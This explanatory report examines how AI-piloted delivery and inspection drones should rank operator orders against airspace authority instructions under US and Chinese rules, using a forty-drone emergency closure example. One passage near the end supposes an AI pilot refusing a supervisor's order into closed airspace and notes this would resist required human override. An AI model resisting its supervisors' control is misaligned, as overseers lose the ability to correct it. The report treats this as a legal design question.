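# How AI-piloted drones should resolve conflicts between operator orders and airspace authority instructions

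## Who gives orders to an autonomous drone, and how the orders come into conflict

A civil drone is an aircraft with nobody aboard, and on many drones software now does most of the flying. It follows a route, avoids obstacles and brings the aircraft home when the battery runs low. Companies and public agencies use these drones to deliver shopping, inspect power lines and survey emergency scenes. The *operator* is the company or person that runs the drones, decides where they go and is legally responsible for their flights. An *authority* is a public body entitled to restrict or direct flight, including by closing areas to drones or ordering them to stop. Air traffic control and aviation regulators are authorities, as are the police where the law gives them that power.

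Most of the time a drone can follow both its operator's orders and the airspace authority's instructions. When it cannot, it needs a *precedence rule* to determine which instruction prevails. In a crewed aircraft, the captain applies such rules using training and judgement. In a drone that no person is steering, they are applied by the *AI pilot*, the software, at least partly learned from data, that chooses the drone's actions in flight.

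### Flight out of sight, and one person for many drones

Part 107, which has governed small commercial drones in the United States since 2016, requires the remote pilot to keep the aircraft in view. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, based the rule on the old principle that every pilot must see and avoid other aircraft, which a remote pilot does by watching from the ground (FAA, *Drone Integration BVLOS Concept of Operations*, 2025).

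In flight *beyond visual line of sight* (BVLOS), no person responsible for the drone can see it, so sensors, radio broadcasts from other aircraft and shared flight plans have to replace the pilot's eyesight. With no pilot nearby to notice a rescue helicopter coming over the trees or hear a police officer say to land, every instruction has to arrive as data or through somebody in an office.

Most American operators need an individual waiver to fly this way, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, an August 2026 analysis from CSIS, a Washington policy institute. Delivery companies also need an air carrier certificate, according to the FAA's *Package Delivery by Drone (Part 135)*. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, to replace the case-by-case waivers. Ryan's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported on 3 December 2026 that the final text was still under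 federal review, four days before its legal deadline. The wording of Part 108 may therefore still change.

When nobody has to watch a drone, one pilot can fly several at once. Operators want this mainly because it saves on wages. BVLOS waivers used to assume one pilot for each drone, which makes a large fleet very expensive to staff, according to the trade news site DroneXL (2026). In March 2026 twelve public safety agencies had permission for one pilot to fly up to four drones from the American manufacturer Skydio. By July the FAA's *Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2026) allowed Skydio itself up to twenty per pilot. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) had given Wing, the delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, a limit of fifty for three months in the summer of 2025, though only over ground closed to outsiders.

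Under Part 108, the FAA would judge proposals to fly several drones case by case, according to its *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. Autonomy Global (2025) adds that nobody could oversee more drones than they can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. The emergency requirement is much harder to meet. Skydio's automatic return for a low battery or a lost radio link runs separately on each drone, so one failing aircraft need not take up all of the pilot's attention. This helps far less with a *closure*, a volume of airspace that an authority shuts to some or all drones for a stated time, because a closure can affect every drone in a fleet at once.

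### How each order reaches the aircraft

An operator's order rarely takes the form of a direct command. At Wing, the company's navigation system plans a route for the delivery, and the aircraft flies it without anyone touching a control, as Blanks describes in *Wing unveils first-of-its-kind Remote Operations Center for drone delivery*. The drone receives a path with a task at the end.

The supervisor is the person watching the fleet at that moment. Current waivers use the title "remote pilot in command", while Part 108 would create a "flight coordinator" who oversees flights directly and steps in when safety requires it. At Wing, the supervisor sees the state of the system, the weather, other air traffic and any alerts, but has no joystick or live camera picture. Skydio's supervisor, by contrast, can take manual control of any drone with a single click. If a low-flying crewed aircraft appears,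 the supervisor can use one "Fleet Command" to make all the drones pause, descend or return to land. A supervisor's pause can contradict the delivery route that the same company issued a minute earlier, but the company can resolve that conflict in its own manual.

Authorities have a less direct route to the drone than the operator does. For a planned closure, they publish a notice that the operator is supposed to read before the flight. For anything sudden, they have to contact someone. Both waivers reserve the FAA's power to cancel or delay any flight that puts people or property in jeopardy, but neither requires a channel from the FAA or a controller to the aircraft. An order to stop goes to the operator's staff or computers, which relay it to the drone, so the authority relies on the operator to deliver an order that may overrule the operator's own. Police are in much the same position,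 since the FAA's concept of operations has them locate and identify the drone's operator when public safety is at risk. They may also be able to jam, intercept or disable the drone, because a recent federal law, the Safer Skies Act, extended to state and local authorities powers that only a few federal agencies held before.

A *traffic service* sits between these parties and shares flight plans and restrictions digitally among drone operators. The general name for such a service is UTM, and the European Union's version is U-space. Around Dallas, the FAA let Wing and its rival Zipline use one to manage encounters between their drones, under FAA oversight. Daleo reported that no private company had held this permission before. A message from a traffic service may carry an authority's closure, a competitor's flight plan or an avoidance manoeuvre calculated by the service itself. The drone should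 give these different degrees of obedience, but it may not be able to tell them apart by the message's format alone. Under the American proposal, an operator could also act as its own data service provider.

The manufacturer gives its orders months in advance, through the drone's software. For example, an engineer programs the drone to fly home when its battery falls below a certain level, regardless of its delivery route. The manufacturer may also build in a *geofence*, a boundary stored in or sent to the drone that makes it warn, stop or turn back. Under Part 108, manufacturers would test each model against industry standards and set its operating limits.

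The AI pilot receives orders from all the other parties and gives none itself. It has to turn the orders it receives into a single movement of the aircraft.

### How much present drones decide for themselves

Current drones decide less than the word "autonomous" suggests. Most of what they do is scripted automation, in which an engineer specifies the trigger and the response in advance. A learned system can look identical from the ground, but its behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody has written out what the aircraft will do in each situation.

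The Skydio waiver of July 2026 describes almost entirely scripted automation. The pilot or the company plans the routes before the flight, and the aircraft follow them automatically inside a geofence. The ground station stores preset emergency actions, such as returning, descending or holding position. Wing's 2025 waiver describes the same design and also requires drones to wait at set points along the route until someone visually confirms that they are in the right place. The waivers are good evidence because they bind the companies, but they record what the FAA permits, not everything the software could do.

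The companies' own descriptions suggest more autonomy but are harder to interpret. Blanks writes that Wing's system plans its own routes, checks its own health and responds to contingencies, but doesn't say whether any of this is learned. Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* credits "the world's most advanced AI and sensors" and describes the supervisor's new job as "orchestration". Skydio may well use learned software to see and avoid obstacles, but the functions that respond to orders are, according to DroneXL, buttons and fixed triggers. Aloft, a drone software company, told the FAA in its comments on Part 108 that most BVLOS flights today "aren't fully autonomous" and mix automation with human control.

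None of these sources describes a drone that chooses between an operator's order and an authority's. People already write precedence rules, but only for one pair of instructions at a time. Under the Skydio waiver, the return-home function must not take the drone outside its permitted volume, which ranks the boundary above the route home. The waiver also prevails over the company's operations manual. This approach works while there are few pairs and someone has thought of them all, but the number of pairs grows with every new party that can send a message. Automated delivery is already a large business, and Wing claims thousands of home deliveries a day, according to DroneXL's *Wing* (2026).

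### Real and apparent conflicts

Two instructions can differ without conflicting. An operator may always set stricter limits than the authority does. Suppose the authority permits flight up to 60 metres and the operator's manual requires drones to stay below 45. A drone at 40 metres obeys both, because permission to fly higher is not an order to do so.

A conflict between the operator's order and the airspace authority's instruction is only apparent if at least one flight would satisfy both and the drone can physically fly it, given its battery, its speed and the wind. The drone should then make that flight. If no such flight exists, the conflict is real.

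An order to deliver a parcel conflicts with an airspace closure if the customer's house is inside the closed area and the parcel has to arrive before the area reopens. Without the deadline, there would be no conflict, because the drone could wait outside or go home and try again later. Drones could probably avoid much apparent disobedience by asking whether the operator wants the order carried out immediately.

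The set F matters because some conflicts have nothing to do with the operator. For example, a controller might tell a drone to hold when it has four minutes of battery left and is three minutes from a landing site. The drone can hold for one minute and still reach the site. If it holds longer, it will come down somewhere else, and once the battery is nearly flat, no flight can satisfy the instruction. A ∩ F is then empty, whatever the operator wants. On receiving the instruction, the drone could have calculated when this would happen and warned someone.

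Real conflicts come in four kinds, according to what stands against the operator's order.

| The order conflicts with | Example | Where the difficulty lies |
|---|---|---|
| a live instruction | A controller tells one drone to hold while its route has it moving on | It concerns a particular flight and can change from minute to minute |
| a published closure | A delivery route crosses airspace shut for a football match | The notice was out before take-off, so the plan was wrong from the start |
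| a geofence | The route crosses a boundary stored in the drone | The boundary may be an old or rough copy of the actual restriction |
| an emergency directive | An authority tells all drones to clear an area for a rescue flight | Time is short, lives may depend on it, and many drones must react together |

Published closures are the easiest to foresee, but drones still fly into them. CSIS cites a National Football League count of over 2,800 drones in restricted airspace near the league's stadiums during the 2023 season, up from about a dozen in 2017. The count does not separate pilots who knew of the restriction from those who did not, or manual flights from automatic ones, so we can learn little from it about AI pilots.

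Unlike the other orders, a geofence applies without anyone giving an instruction at the time. It can even conflict with an order from the same authority that required it. The Skydio waiver requires a geofence around the area of operation, so a controller who tells one of those drones to leave eastwards at once may be ordering it across that boundary.

### The forty-drone case

Suppose forty delivery drones are flying over a city, spread evenly across a circle of 2 km radius. An authority closes the whole circle for a rescue helicopter and gives 90 seconds' notice. The operator orders the drones to complete their deliveries.

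The operator may be making an honest mistake. Its dispatch software may not have registered the closure, or a manager may think that drones at 60 metres will stay well below a helicopter, forgetting that a rescue helicopter comes down to land.

The circle covers about 12.6 square kilometres, so each drone is roughly 560 metres from its nearest neighbours. Half of the drones are within 590 metres of the edge. One at the exact centre would have to fly 2 km, averaging 22 metres per second (80 km/h) from the instant the notice arrived, to get out in time. The aircraft might resemble Wing's, which according to DroneXL weigh 14 to 24 pounds (6 to 11 kg), lower their parcels on a tether and carry no parachute. Some of the forty will be lowering a parcel when the notice arrives.

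At Skydio's limit of twenty drones per person, two supervisors would share the fleet, and each would have four and a half seconds per drone, too little time to direct the drones one by one. A single command to the whole fleet is quick enough, but each of the obvious commands can create a hazard. "Pause" leaves forty drones hovering in the helicopter's airspace. "Return" sends many of them across the middle of the circle if the store they came from is there. "Land" brings them down on whatever is below, which in a city may be a road.

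The forty drones do not all face the same problem. A drone whose customer lives outside the circle may be able to leave and still deliver, in which case its orders do not conflict. If the customer lives inside, the orders conflict as long as the operator insists on delivery during the closure. A drone near the centre that is too slow to reach the edge in time cannot fully obey the authority even if it ignores the operator, so a rule that puts the authority first is not enough to determine what it should do.

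## What United States rules put first

American aviation law settles most conflicts between orders by making one person responsible for each flight and specifying whom that person must obey. In a crewed aircraft that person is the *pilot in command*, usually the captain, and for a small drone it is a pilot on the ground. The proposed Part 108 would remove the pilot from flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), and much of the debate is over who would take over the pilot's duties.

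### The captain, the controller and the company

Two sections of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations set the order of precedence for crewed aircraft. Section 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and "the final authority" on its operation. If an emergency in flight needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general flight rules in Part 91, but only as far as the emergency requires. The FAA can ask for a written report afterwards.

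Under Section 91.123, a pilot who has a *clearance*, a controller's permission to fly a particular route or height, may depart from it only if the controller has amended it, there is an emergency, or the pilot is responding to a climb or descent command from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Wherever controllers are directing traffic, nobody may operate an aircraft against their instructions except in an emergency. A pilot who departs from an instruction must tell the controller as soon as possible, and a pilot who is unsure what a clearance means must ask at once.

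In ordinary flight, the captain's final authority overrides the company's orders but not the controller's instructions. An emergency takes priority over both. Neither section mentions an employer's orders, and an airline's order to ignore a controller gives the captain no defence. The airline would be breaking the rule too, because the regulations define "operate" to include causing or authorising a flight as well as piloting it.

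On scheduled airline flights, the company's orders also go through a dispatcher, who plans and follows the flight from the ground. The FAA describes the dispatcher as sharing "joint responsibility" with the pilot in command. Dispatchers hold their own federal certificate, and either the dispatcher or the pilot can stop a flight they think is unsafe, even if the company wants it to go ahead.

### The remote pilot under Part 107

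Part 107 uses nearly the same words as section 91.3 to give the remote pilot in command final authority over the drone and the power to break rules in an emergency. The remote pilot must also be able to direct the drone well enough to keep it within the law. According to the National Academies, this holds even when the whole flight is preprogrammed, because the pilot has to be able to take direct command to avoid a collision or give way.

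The FAA can waive parts of Part 107, including the line-of-sight rule and the limit of one drone per pilot, but not the sections on final authority and emergencies. A pilot who supervises twenty drones under a waiver is therefore still the final authority over all twenty, even if they can do little to control any one of them.

Unlike the crewed rules, Part 107 has no general duty to obey a controller's live instructions, and section 91.123 does not apply to Part 107 flights. The pilot needs permission before entering the controlled airspace around airports and must not interfere with airport traffic. The drone must give way to every crewed aircraft and keep out of areas that the FAA has temporarily restricted. A controller can attach conditions to the permission, and a drone that breaks them is flying without permission. Such conditions work well for setting limits in advance but less well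 for ordering a drone to move immediately.

Delivery companies with an air carrier certificate also fly under Part 91, apart from any exemptions, so section 91.123 binds their pilots directly. The pilots of two similar drones over the same street may have different duties to the same controller, depending on which rules their companies fly under.

The police have less power over a flight than the FAA does. Under Part 107, a remote pilot must show a certificate to any officer who asks, but the rule does not put the officer in command of the aircraft. A police order to land must be based on another law, often a state law.

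### Part 108 and its two new jobs

Part 108 is still a proposal. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 gave the agency sixteen months from publishing the draft to issue a final rule, which makes the deadline 7 December 2026. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the text since 10 July, according to Ryan. FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that an executive order of June 2025 asked for the final rule within nine months, a target that has already passed. If the FAA missed the December deadline, the draft would not take effect automatically, and Part 91, Part 107 and the individual waivers would continue to apply.

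The draft divides the pilot's job between the flight coordinator, who oversees the flights, and an *operations supervisor*. In Autonomy Global's summary, the supervisor is responsible for safety, legal compliance and adequate staff training across the company. Neither would need a pilot certificate, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*.

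The FAA expects the aircraft to fly themselves, leaving little piloting to do. It therefore argues that certification "is not consistent with the envisioned UAS" (unmanned aircraft system, meaning the drone and its ground equipment), in a passage quoted in DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). The coordinator would give high-level commands through the automation and would not steer, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). Many operators objected that this removes the human safeguard and would ground companies that rely on skilled manual pilots. Operators could not just stay under the old rules, because the draft would end new Part 107 waivers for flights beyond visual line of sight.

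Operators would also need written FAA approval for each area where they plan to fly. DroneUp, a drone delivery company, wants to replace this approval with a notification. Controlled airspace would have stricter conditions. *Part 108 Update FAA Reopens Comment Period for 14 Days*, by the law firm Adams and Reese, discusses a section that would require drones in the airspace around the busiest airports (Classes B and C) to detect aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

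It is less clear how drones will work with controllers day to day. General Aviation News (2025) reports that the Experimental Aircraft Association, which represents recreational pilots and aircraft builders, found drone traffic services incompatible with air traffic control's technology. If that remains so, a controller's instruction will still have to reach the drone through a phone call or a separate message. The FAA is still studying the problem. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) describes a new phase of the agency's BEYOND programme that will examine drones at airports and in controlled airspace.

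The draft also requires operators to coordinate with one another. Before take-off, an operator must share where and when its drone will fly, and change the plan if it overlaps with another drone's. During the flight, the operator must check that the drone is keeping to the plan. According to the business aviation association NBAA (2025), operators could choose whether to use an outside data service for this, which would be certified under a companion rule, Part 146.

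This duty can conflict with an authority's instruction. A drone that rushes to leave closed airspace may exit the space its operator reserved and enter space another operator is using. The closure requires the drone to leave but doesn't specify a route, and forty drones leaving at once could disrupt many plans.

### Who has the last word when nobody is the pilot

On paper, the operations supervisor comes first. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* quotes draft text that makes the supervisor the "final authority", the phrase that section 91.3 uses for a captain. A captain sits in the aircraft, hears the controller and operates the controls, but the supervisor runs a department and may be unavailable when the controller calls.

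When the forty drones have 90 seconds to leave the circle, the flight coordinator sees the alert but has only a few broad commands to choose from. The supervisor has more authority but probably doesn't know about the alert yet. If neither acts in time, the drones do whatever an engineer programmed or trained them to do months earlier. The supervisor can exercise final authority over slow decisions as they arise, such as whether to launch in bad weather, but over fast ones only beforehand, by approving the manual and the software.

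Emergencies raise the same difficulty. Section 91.3 lets the pilot in command break rules in an emergency. A rule that doesn't provide for a pilot has to give that power to someone else, and a person in an office can use it only if their command reaches the drone in time. Otherwise, the software must already include the exception.

The loss of the certificate would also remove a strong personal reason to refuse an illegal company order. A captain who follows one can lose a licence and a career, while a flight coordinator would have no licence to lose. Commercial UAV News' *The Notice of Proposed Rulemaking for Part 108 Is Finally Here* describes the change as a move from individual certification to "organizational accountability". The operator would give the order, employ the person who might question it and be responsible for the result.

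There is a good case for holding the company responsible, because it chooses the routes, the software and the number of staff, and penalties on it affect those decisions. A licensed pilot assigned to fifty self-flying drones might have little control over them and serve mainly to take the blame.

The critics want to restore the remote pilot, though not all for the same flights. DroneUp opposes removing the remote pilot at all and calls the term "flight coordinator" ambiguous. DroneXL's *FAA Forgot Drone Pilot in Part 108* (2025) proposes keeping the draft largely unchanged and adding a separate regulatory route for low-risk flights, with a certified remote pilot who steers by hand or follows a simple preset path. Duquette, a former airline dispatcher, asks in *Clear Words, Safer Skies* for clearer wording and more accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions.

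The DroneXL proposal makes sense for the flights it covers, where a pilot can still do something useful. It would not help the forty drones much, because a licensed pilot would have the same four and a half seconds for each one. A licence could still give someone in the control room a reason to refuse when the company orders a flight to continue. An operator could achieve part of this by stating in its manual that a coordinator may always stop a flight and that no manager may reverse the decision before the drone is on the ground.

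### Right of way

Under Part 107 a drone gives way to every crewed aircraft. Part 108 would reverse this for many encounters. The FAA's notice of January 2026 sets out the proposal, § 108.195(a)(2), under which the drone has the right of way unless one of four exceptions applies:

- The crewed aircraft is broadcasting its position, either by ADS-B Out, a radio transmitter that many aircraft already carry, or by an approved alternative. The general term for such equipment is *electronic conspicuity*.
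- The encounter is in Class B or C airspace.
- The crewed aircraft is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport.
- The encounter is over a "Category 5" area, which means within half a mile of a map cell with at least 2,500 people.

The agricultural pilots' association NAAA also points out that in "shielded areas", close to structures where the FAA expects no crewed aircraft, a drone would not have to give way even to an aircraft that is broadcasting its position. Crop-dusting pilots have reason to worry about that expectation because they fly low, near power lines and other obstacles.

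According to the FAA, more than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the draft discussed right of way. *Part 108* (Huber, 2025), a review for helicopter operators, also gives a total of nearly 3,100, but the federal record of the proposal shows 1,025,014. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) called the scheme "fraught with ambiguity and operational unrealities". It argues that broadcasts add a useful layer of safety but should not decide who gives way. It also says the FAA is sparing drone companies the cost of a responsibility that every other operator accepts. The draft covers drones of up to 1,320 pounds (600 kg), so a pilot may encounter one much larger than a delivery drone.

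Arithmetic supports the pilots. Long-standing FAA guidance allows 12.5 seconds for a pilot to notice another aircraft, recognise the danger and turn away. In that time, a light aeroplane flying at 50 metres per second and a drone coming towards it at 30 metres per second close a distance of one kilometre. At that distance, a drone 1.5 metres wide looks about as big as a pea five metres away. A pilot can't reliably give way to something that small, even if the law requires it.

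AOPA also points to two Amazon delivery drones that hit a crane in Arizona in October 2025, during the comment period. Like the kind of aircraft in dispute, a crane does not broadcast its position. But a crane is stationary, and a drone might detect a moving aeroplane better or worse. The crash therefore shows that onboard detection can fail, but not how often it would fail with these aircraft.

Supporters reply that the two kinds of aircraft would rarely meet. Furchtgott-Roth notes that drones would stay below 400 feet, which leaves 100 feet between them and the legal minimum height for crewed flight. This argument is fair for most aeroplanes but weaker for crop dusters and for helicopters, which may legally fly lower when they can do so safely.

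DroneUp agrees with the pilots that the right-of-way change is a mistake, but wants the government to make crewed aircraft broadcast their position. If they all did, the first exception would always apply and drones would give way almost everywhere, much as they do now. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether crewed aircraft operators pay for transmitters or drone operators pay for sensors that can detect aircraft without them. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input on Expansive Drone Rule* reports that commenters also complained that the right of way would vary from place to place.

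The FAA reopened comments on these provisions for 14 days, until 11 February 2026. NBAA asked it to set up a group of experts on electronic conspicuity. According to Ryan, a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones. The right-of-way section may be the part of the draft most likely to change.

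An operator can tell its drones to give way to any crewed aircraft they detect, because having the right of way permits a drone to continue but does not require it to. This would delay a few deliveries, but the AI pilot would not have to determine the airspace class, the population below, whether the other aircraft is broadcasting and whether it is landing. It would also protect an air ambulance whose transmitter failed as it landed on a road in a thinly populated suburb. A drone could otherwise have the right of way there, because the road is not a heliport.

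### What the operator's manual still has to decide

United States rules are mostly clear that an operator's order does not override an airspace authority's instruction. A company cannot authorise its staff or software to break a flight restriction. The law firm Perkins Coie explains that under Part 108 the operations supervisor would have to ensure that every flight meets the regulations, so the supervisor would have a duty to stop an order to fly into closed airspace. The rules give much less detail on how to carry out the authority's instruction.

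| The order conflicts with | What the rules settle | What the manual must decide |
|---|---|---|
| a live instruction | The controller prevails under Part 91; under Part 107, the conditions of the airspace permission do | How the instruction reaches the right drone, and how quickly |
| a published closure | The closure prevails | What a drone does if it is already inside |
| a geofence | A boundary in a waiver binds the company; other boundaries have no general rank | Whether a drone may cross the boundary to obey an authority |
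| an emergency directive | A binding directive prevails over the delivery; a pilot may break rules as far as an emergency requires | Which drones leave, land or wait, and who chooses if nobody can answer in time |

The FAA would examine some of these choices before flights began. Larger fleets, heavier drones and flights over denser areas would need an operating certificate, which requires a safety management system, a training programme and a close FAA review. Smaller operators could fly on a permit with less oversight, so their manuals might get little outside scrutiny until something went wrong.

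In the forty-drone case, the closure begins 90 seconds after the notice. Until then the airspace is open, so a drone that can lower its parcel and leave the circle within a minute breaks no restriction by doing so. The manual has to specify whether it should, given that a snagged tether would leave it hovering in the helicopter's way. Once the closure begins, a drone still inside is in breach whether it hovers, lands or flies towards the edge. The general ban on careless or reckless flying applies to all three actions but doesn't specify which one the AI pilot should choose.

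## What China's low-altitude rules put first

China's rules aim to settle conflicts between a drone operator and an airspace authority before take-off by making the operator ask permission. The main text is the State Council and Central Military Commission's *无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例* (2023), the Interim Regulations on unmanned aircraft flight, in force since 1 January 2024. *民用无人机监管系列（二）：简评《无人驾驶航空器飞行管理暂行条例》* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2023) calls it the first Chinese administrative regulation devoted to drones. The Ministry of Transport's *民用无人驾驶航空器运行安全管理规则* (2024), or CCAR-92, took effect the same day and sets out what civil operators and their remote pilots must do.

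### Military and civil control

China's armed forces and civil administration share control of its airspace. Xi Jinping, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Premier Li Qiang signed the Interim Regulations together. Article 4 puts a national leading body for air traffic management in charge of all drone flight. Under that body, *air traffic bodies* each run their own area. Article 62 defines these as units of either the military or the civil aviation administration, so a delivery company may have its application refused by a military unit.

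The regulations make each air traffic body responsible for its own area and leave major problems to the leading body. They don't rank military controllers above civil ones. An AI pilot therefore needs to identify which body is responsible for the airspace it is in, which can change along a route. A higher body has to approve any flight that crosses from one control area into another.

An air traffic body may delegate some of its work to a traffic service. Under CCAR-92, only one such service at a time may keep aircraft apart or manage traffic flow in a given airspace, and a company that provides this service may not also operate drones. A Chinese drone should therefore never receive conflicting separation instructions from two services, or from a service run by a competing drone operator. The American draft is looser and would let an operator act as its own data service provider.

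### Asking permission the day before

The Interim Regulations divide the sky into *controlled airspace*, where every drone flight needs approval from an air traffic body, and *suitable airspace*, which is open to drones of up to 25 kg. Controlled airspace includes everything more than 120 metres above the ground. It also includes lower airspace over and around airports, borders, military sites, power stations, ports, motorways and electrified railways.

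Local governments publish the exact boundaries, and a city can have no suitable airspace. In August 2025, Beijing designated its whole administrative region as controlled airspace, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Entire Beijing Region Designated as 'No Drone Zone'* (2025).

Where a flight needs approval, the regulations set a timetable for both sides. They also set minimum notice for temporary closures.

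| Event | What the operator must do | What the authorities must do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary flight | Apply by noon the day before | Decide by 9 p.m. the day before |
| Regular flights in a fixed area | Obtain long-term approval, then file each plan by noon the day before | Keep the plan on record |
| Approved flight, on the day | Report readiness an hour before take-off | Confirm before the drone may leave |
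| Emergency mission | Apply 30 minutes before take-off | Decide 10 minutes before take-off |
| Especially urgent mission | Apply at any time | No deadline stated |
| Closure for a major event | Keep out, or get approval | Announce it 24 hours before it starts |
| Closure for an urgent mission | Keep out, or get approval | Announce it 30 minutes before it starts |

The application must name the people who will control the drones and give the route, height, landing sites, means of communication and emergency procedures. If a conflict arises, the air traffic body already knows whom to call and what the drone will do in an emergency.

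Confirmation before take-off gives the authority a second chance to refuse, so a closure that nobody foresaw at 9 p.m. can still keep a drone on the ground the next morning. At this stage, an official who checks the plan against the latest notices would find most of the published closures that American operators miss.

Emergency missions include counter-terrorism, disaster relief and medical rescue. A delivery company carrying blood to a hospital could qualify, because Article 29 depends on the task, not on who owns the drone. Operators on emergency missions may apply as late as half an hour before take-off, but Article 30 requires every approved operator to report an hour before take-off and makes no exception for emergencies.

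The notice period for closures would make the forty-drone case much easier. With 30 minutes' warning, even a drone at the centre of the circle flying at only 10 metres per second could leave in under three and a half minutes, so most of the fleet could finish its deliveries first. The regulations have no procedure for a closure at 90 seconds' notice. A rescue helicopter that needed the airspace that quickly would depend on a controller instructing the operator directly.

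### Why fleets must apply when a single drone need not

Article 31 exempts drones of up to 25 kg from the application if they stay in suitable airspace. Several kinds of flight still require it, including group flights and *distributed operations*.

In a group flight, one system controls several drones at once as they share data and fly fairly close together on the same task, as in a drone light show. Distributed operations split the work of operating a drone among several sites or terminals. A delivery company might have a dispatcher assigning orders in one building, shop staff loading parcels in another and a supervisor watching the flights from a different city.

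The regulations give no reason for treating these flights differently, but their definitions suggest one. A drone counts as micro, light or small only if a person can take over its controls at any time during the flight. The authority can let such a drone fly unannounced because somebody can respond if it causes trouble. In a group flight, one wrong command or missed notice can send many aircraft the wrong way together. In a distributed operation, the person who answers the telephone may be unable to stop the drone. The authority learns from the application how many drones to expect and who controls them.

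Under this definition, an AI-piloted drone that no person could take over would not count as small, even if it weighed only 10 kg. Read literally, the regulations would class it as medium, because that class includes every other drone of up to 150 kg. It would then need an airworthiness certificate and could not use the exemption for suitable airspace.

The forty delivery drones probably wouldn't count as a group flight, since each has its own customer and flies more than half a kilometre from the next. They may well count as a distributed operation. They would probably lose the exemption anyway, because Article 31 also requires an application from drones that drop goods or fly by relay through mobile phone masts or the internet. Few urban delivery fleets could avoid all of these conditions.

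CCAR-92 normally requires the person flying a small drone to hold a licence, but in distributed operations it places that requirement on the operator. The draft of Part 108 similarly moves responsibility from the individual to the company. CCAR-92 still holds individuals accountable for drinking or drug use on duty, and its penalties refer separately to the person responsible for the safe operation of a distributed system.

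### Whom the drone obeys in flight

Article 32 of the Interim Regulations requires anyone flying with approval to stay in contact with the air traffic body and obey it. Under Article 40, when something abnormal happens, the operator must deal with it promptly and follow the air traffic body's instructions. If the problem affects flight safety, the operator must also report it within 24 hours of landing.

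These duties bind the company as well as the remote pilot, so the company can't lawfully order a drone to continue against a controller's instruction. In the most common conflict, then, the controller's instruction clearly takes precedence. This rule covers more flights than its American counterpart because Part 107 contains no general duty to obey a controller's live instructions.

The instruction still has to reach the aircraft. CCAR-92 describes a two-way digital service that sends the drone's identity and movements to the air traffic body and passes the body's instructions back. The instructions go to the operator, as they do in the United States. The rule requires particular flights to use certain services, such as traffic information for BVLOS flight, but this relay is not one of them. An operator could use a telephone to meet the duty to stay in contact, but that would be far too slow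 for forty drones and a 90-second warning.

The right-of-way rules are simpler than those in the American draft. A drone gives way to every crewed aircraft, to unpowered aircraft such as gliders, and to vehicles on land and water. A single drone gives way to a group.

Article 42 lets the air traffic body, the civil aviation authority or the police order a drone to stop flying if it breaks the flight rules, disturbs public order or endangers public safety. They may also use technical means against it, seize equipment and seal the premises. Article 41 allows the police to deal first with unidentified or offending low-flying objects when conditions are favourable. The armed forces and police may own equipment that jams, takes over, captures or destroys drones. Managers of certain sites at high risk of terrorist attack may also own such equipment, with police authorisation.

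Because these powers overlap, two authorities could give a drone conflicting orders without the operator being involved. Suppose a controller tells a drone to leave an area by the north while a police officer on the ground orders it to land at once. Article 42 gives both of their organisations power to stop an offending drone but has no rule for whose order prevails. If the drone is obeying the rules, the controller has the stronger claim, because every approved flight must obey air traffic management, while the police power in Article 42 depends on an offence or a danger. That reasoning doesn't settle the matter for a drone already in breach, and its operator would have to get the two authorities to agree.

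An operator that breaches its duties in flight can face a fine of up to 10,000 yuan, or up to 100,000 yuan in serious cases. In serious cases, the air traffic body also stops the operator flying for six to twelve months, and the aviation authority may cancel its permits. A large delivery company would worry more about these penalties than about the fines, which are small.

### A human who can always override

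CCAR-92 treats autonomy as a mode of flight that a person supervises. Under section 92.633, the remote pilot of a BVLOS flight must be able to control the drone at any time, including by overriding automatic flight. The rule doesn't distinguish scripted automation from a learned AI pilot. It also sets no maximum number of drones per person, although the regulator can attach limits to an operator's certificate.

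This requirement is harder to meet in practice when an emergency affects a whole fleet. The section requires the means to intervene but does not specify how many drones a person must be able to rescue at once.

The human override can also undermine the authority's instructions. If the AI pilot receives the closure and turns towards the edge of the circle, a supervisor who hasn't seen the notice might send the drone back to its customer. That order would be unlawful once the closure began, but an AI pilot that refused it would be resisting the human control that section 92.633 requires. CCAR-92 also requires small and larger drones to carry a geofence, which might block the order if somebody had loaded the new closure in time. The rule doesn't specify whether the human override should take priority over the geofence. An operator could avoid the problem by having its control software reject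 orders into closed airspace before they reach the drone, since CCAR-92 requires remote pilots to respect the limits in that software.

Legal responsibility becomes harder to assign as drones make more decisions themselves. An article in the Procuratorial Daily (2025), the newspaper of China's prosecutors, argues that existing supervision focuses on the product and the person, and that drones able to choose their own actions would pose a great challenge to police and courts. It recommends leaving the industry room for trial and error while looking for new rules. For now, because operators must keep a human override, the law can still treat them and their staff as the ones flying the drone.

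### Departing from the rules in an emergency

An American remote pilot may break the Part 107 rules as far as an emergency requires, but Chinese law gives remote pilots much less freedom to deviate. The Ministry of Transport's general rules for civil flight, *一般运行和飞行规则* (CCAR-91, 2022), exclude civil drones in their article on scope, so a remote pilot cannot rely on the powers those rules give a captain.

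Section 92.687 of CCAR-92 gives the drone's captain the final decision from the moment the aircraft starts to move until it stops. If an emergency endangers people on the ground and the captain has to break local rules or procedures, they must promptly tell the local authorities. The section covers only "certified" operations, which are those that carry people or dangerous goods, fly large drones over dense populations, fly internationally under instrument flight rules, or present some other high risk.

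Even there, the power is narrow. The text requires a report but only implies permission to depart from the rules. It mentions people on the ground but not the crew of a nearby helicopter. "Local rules or procedures" might include a controller's instruction, but it could also mean only the rules of the area the drone is flying over.

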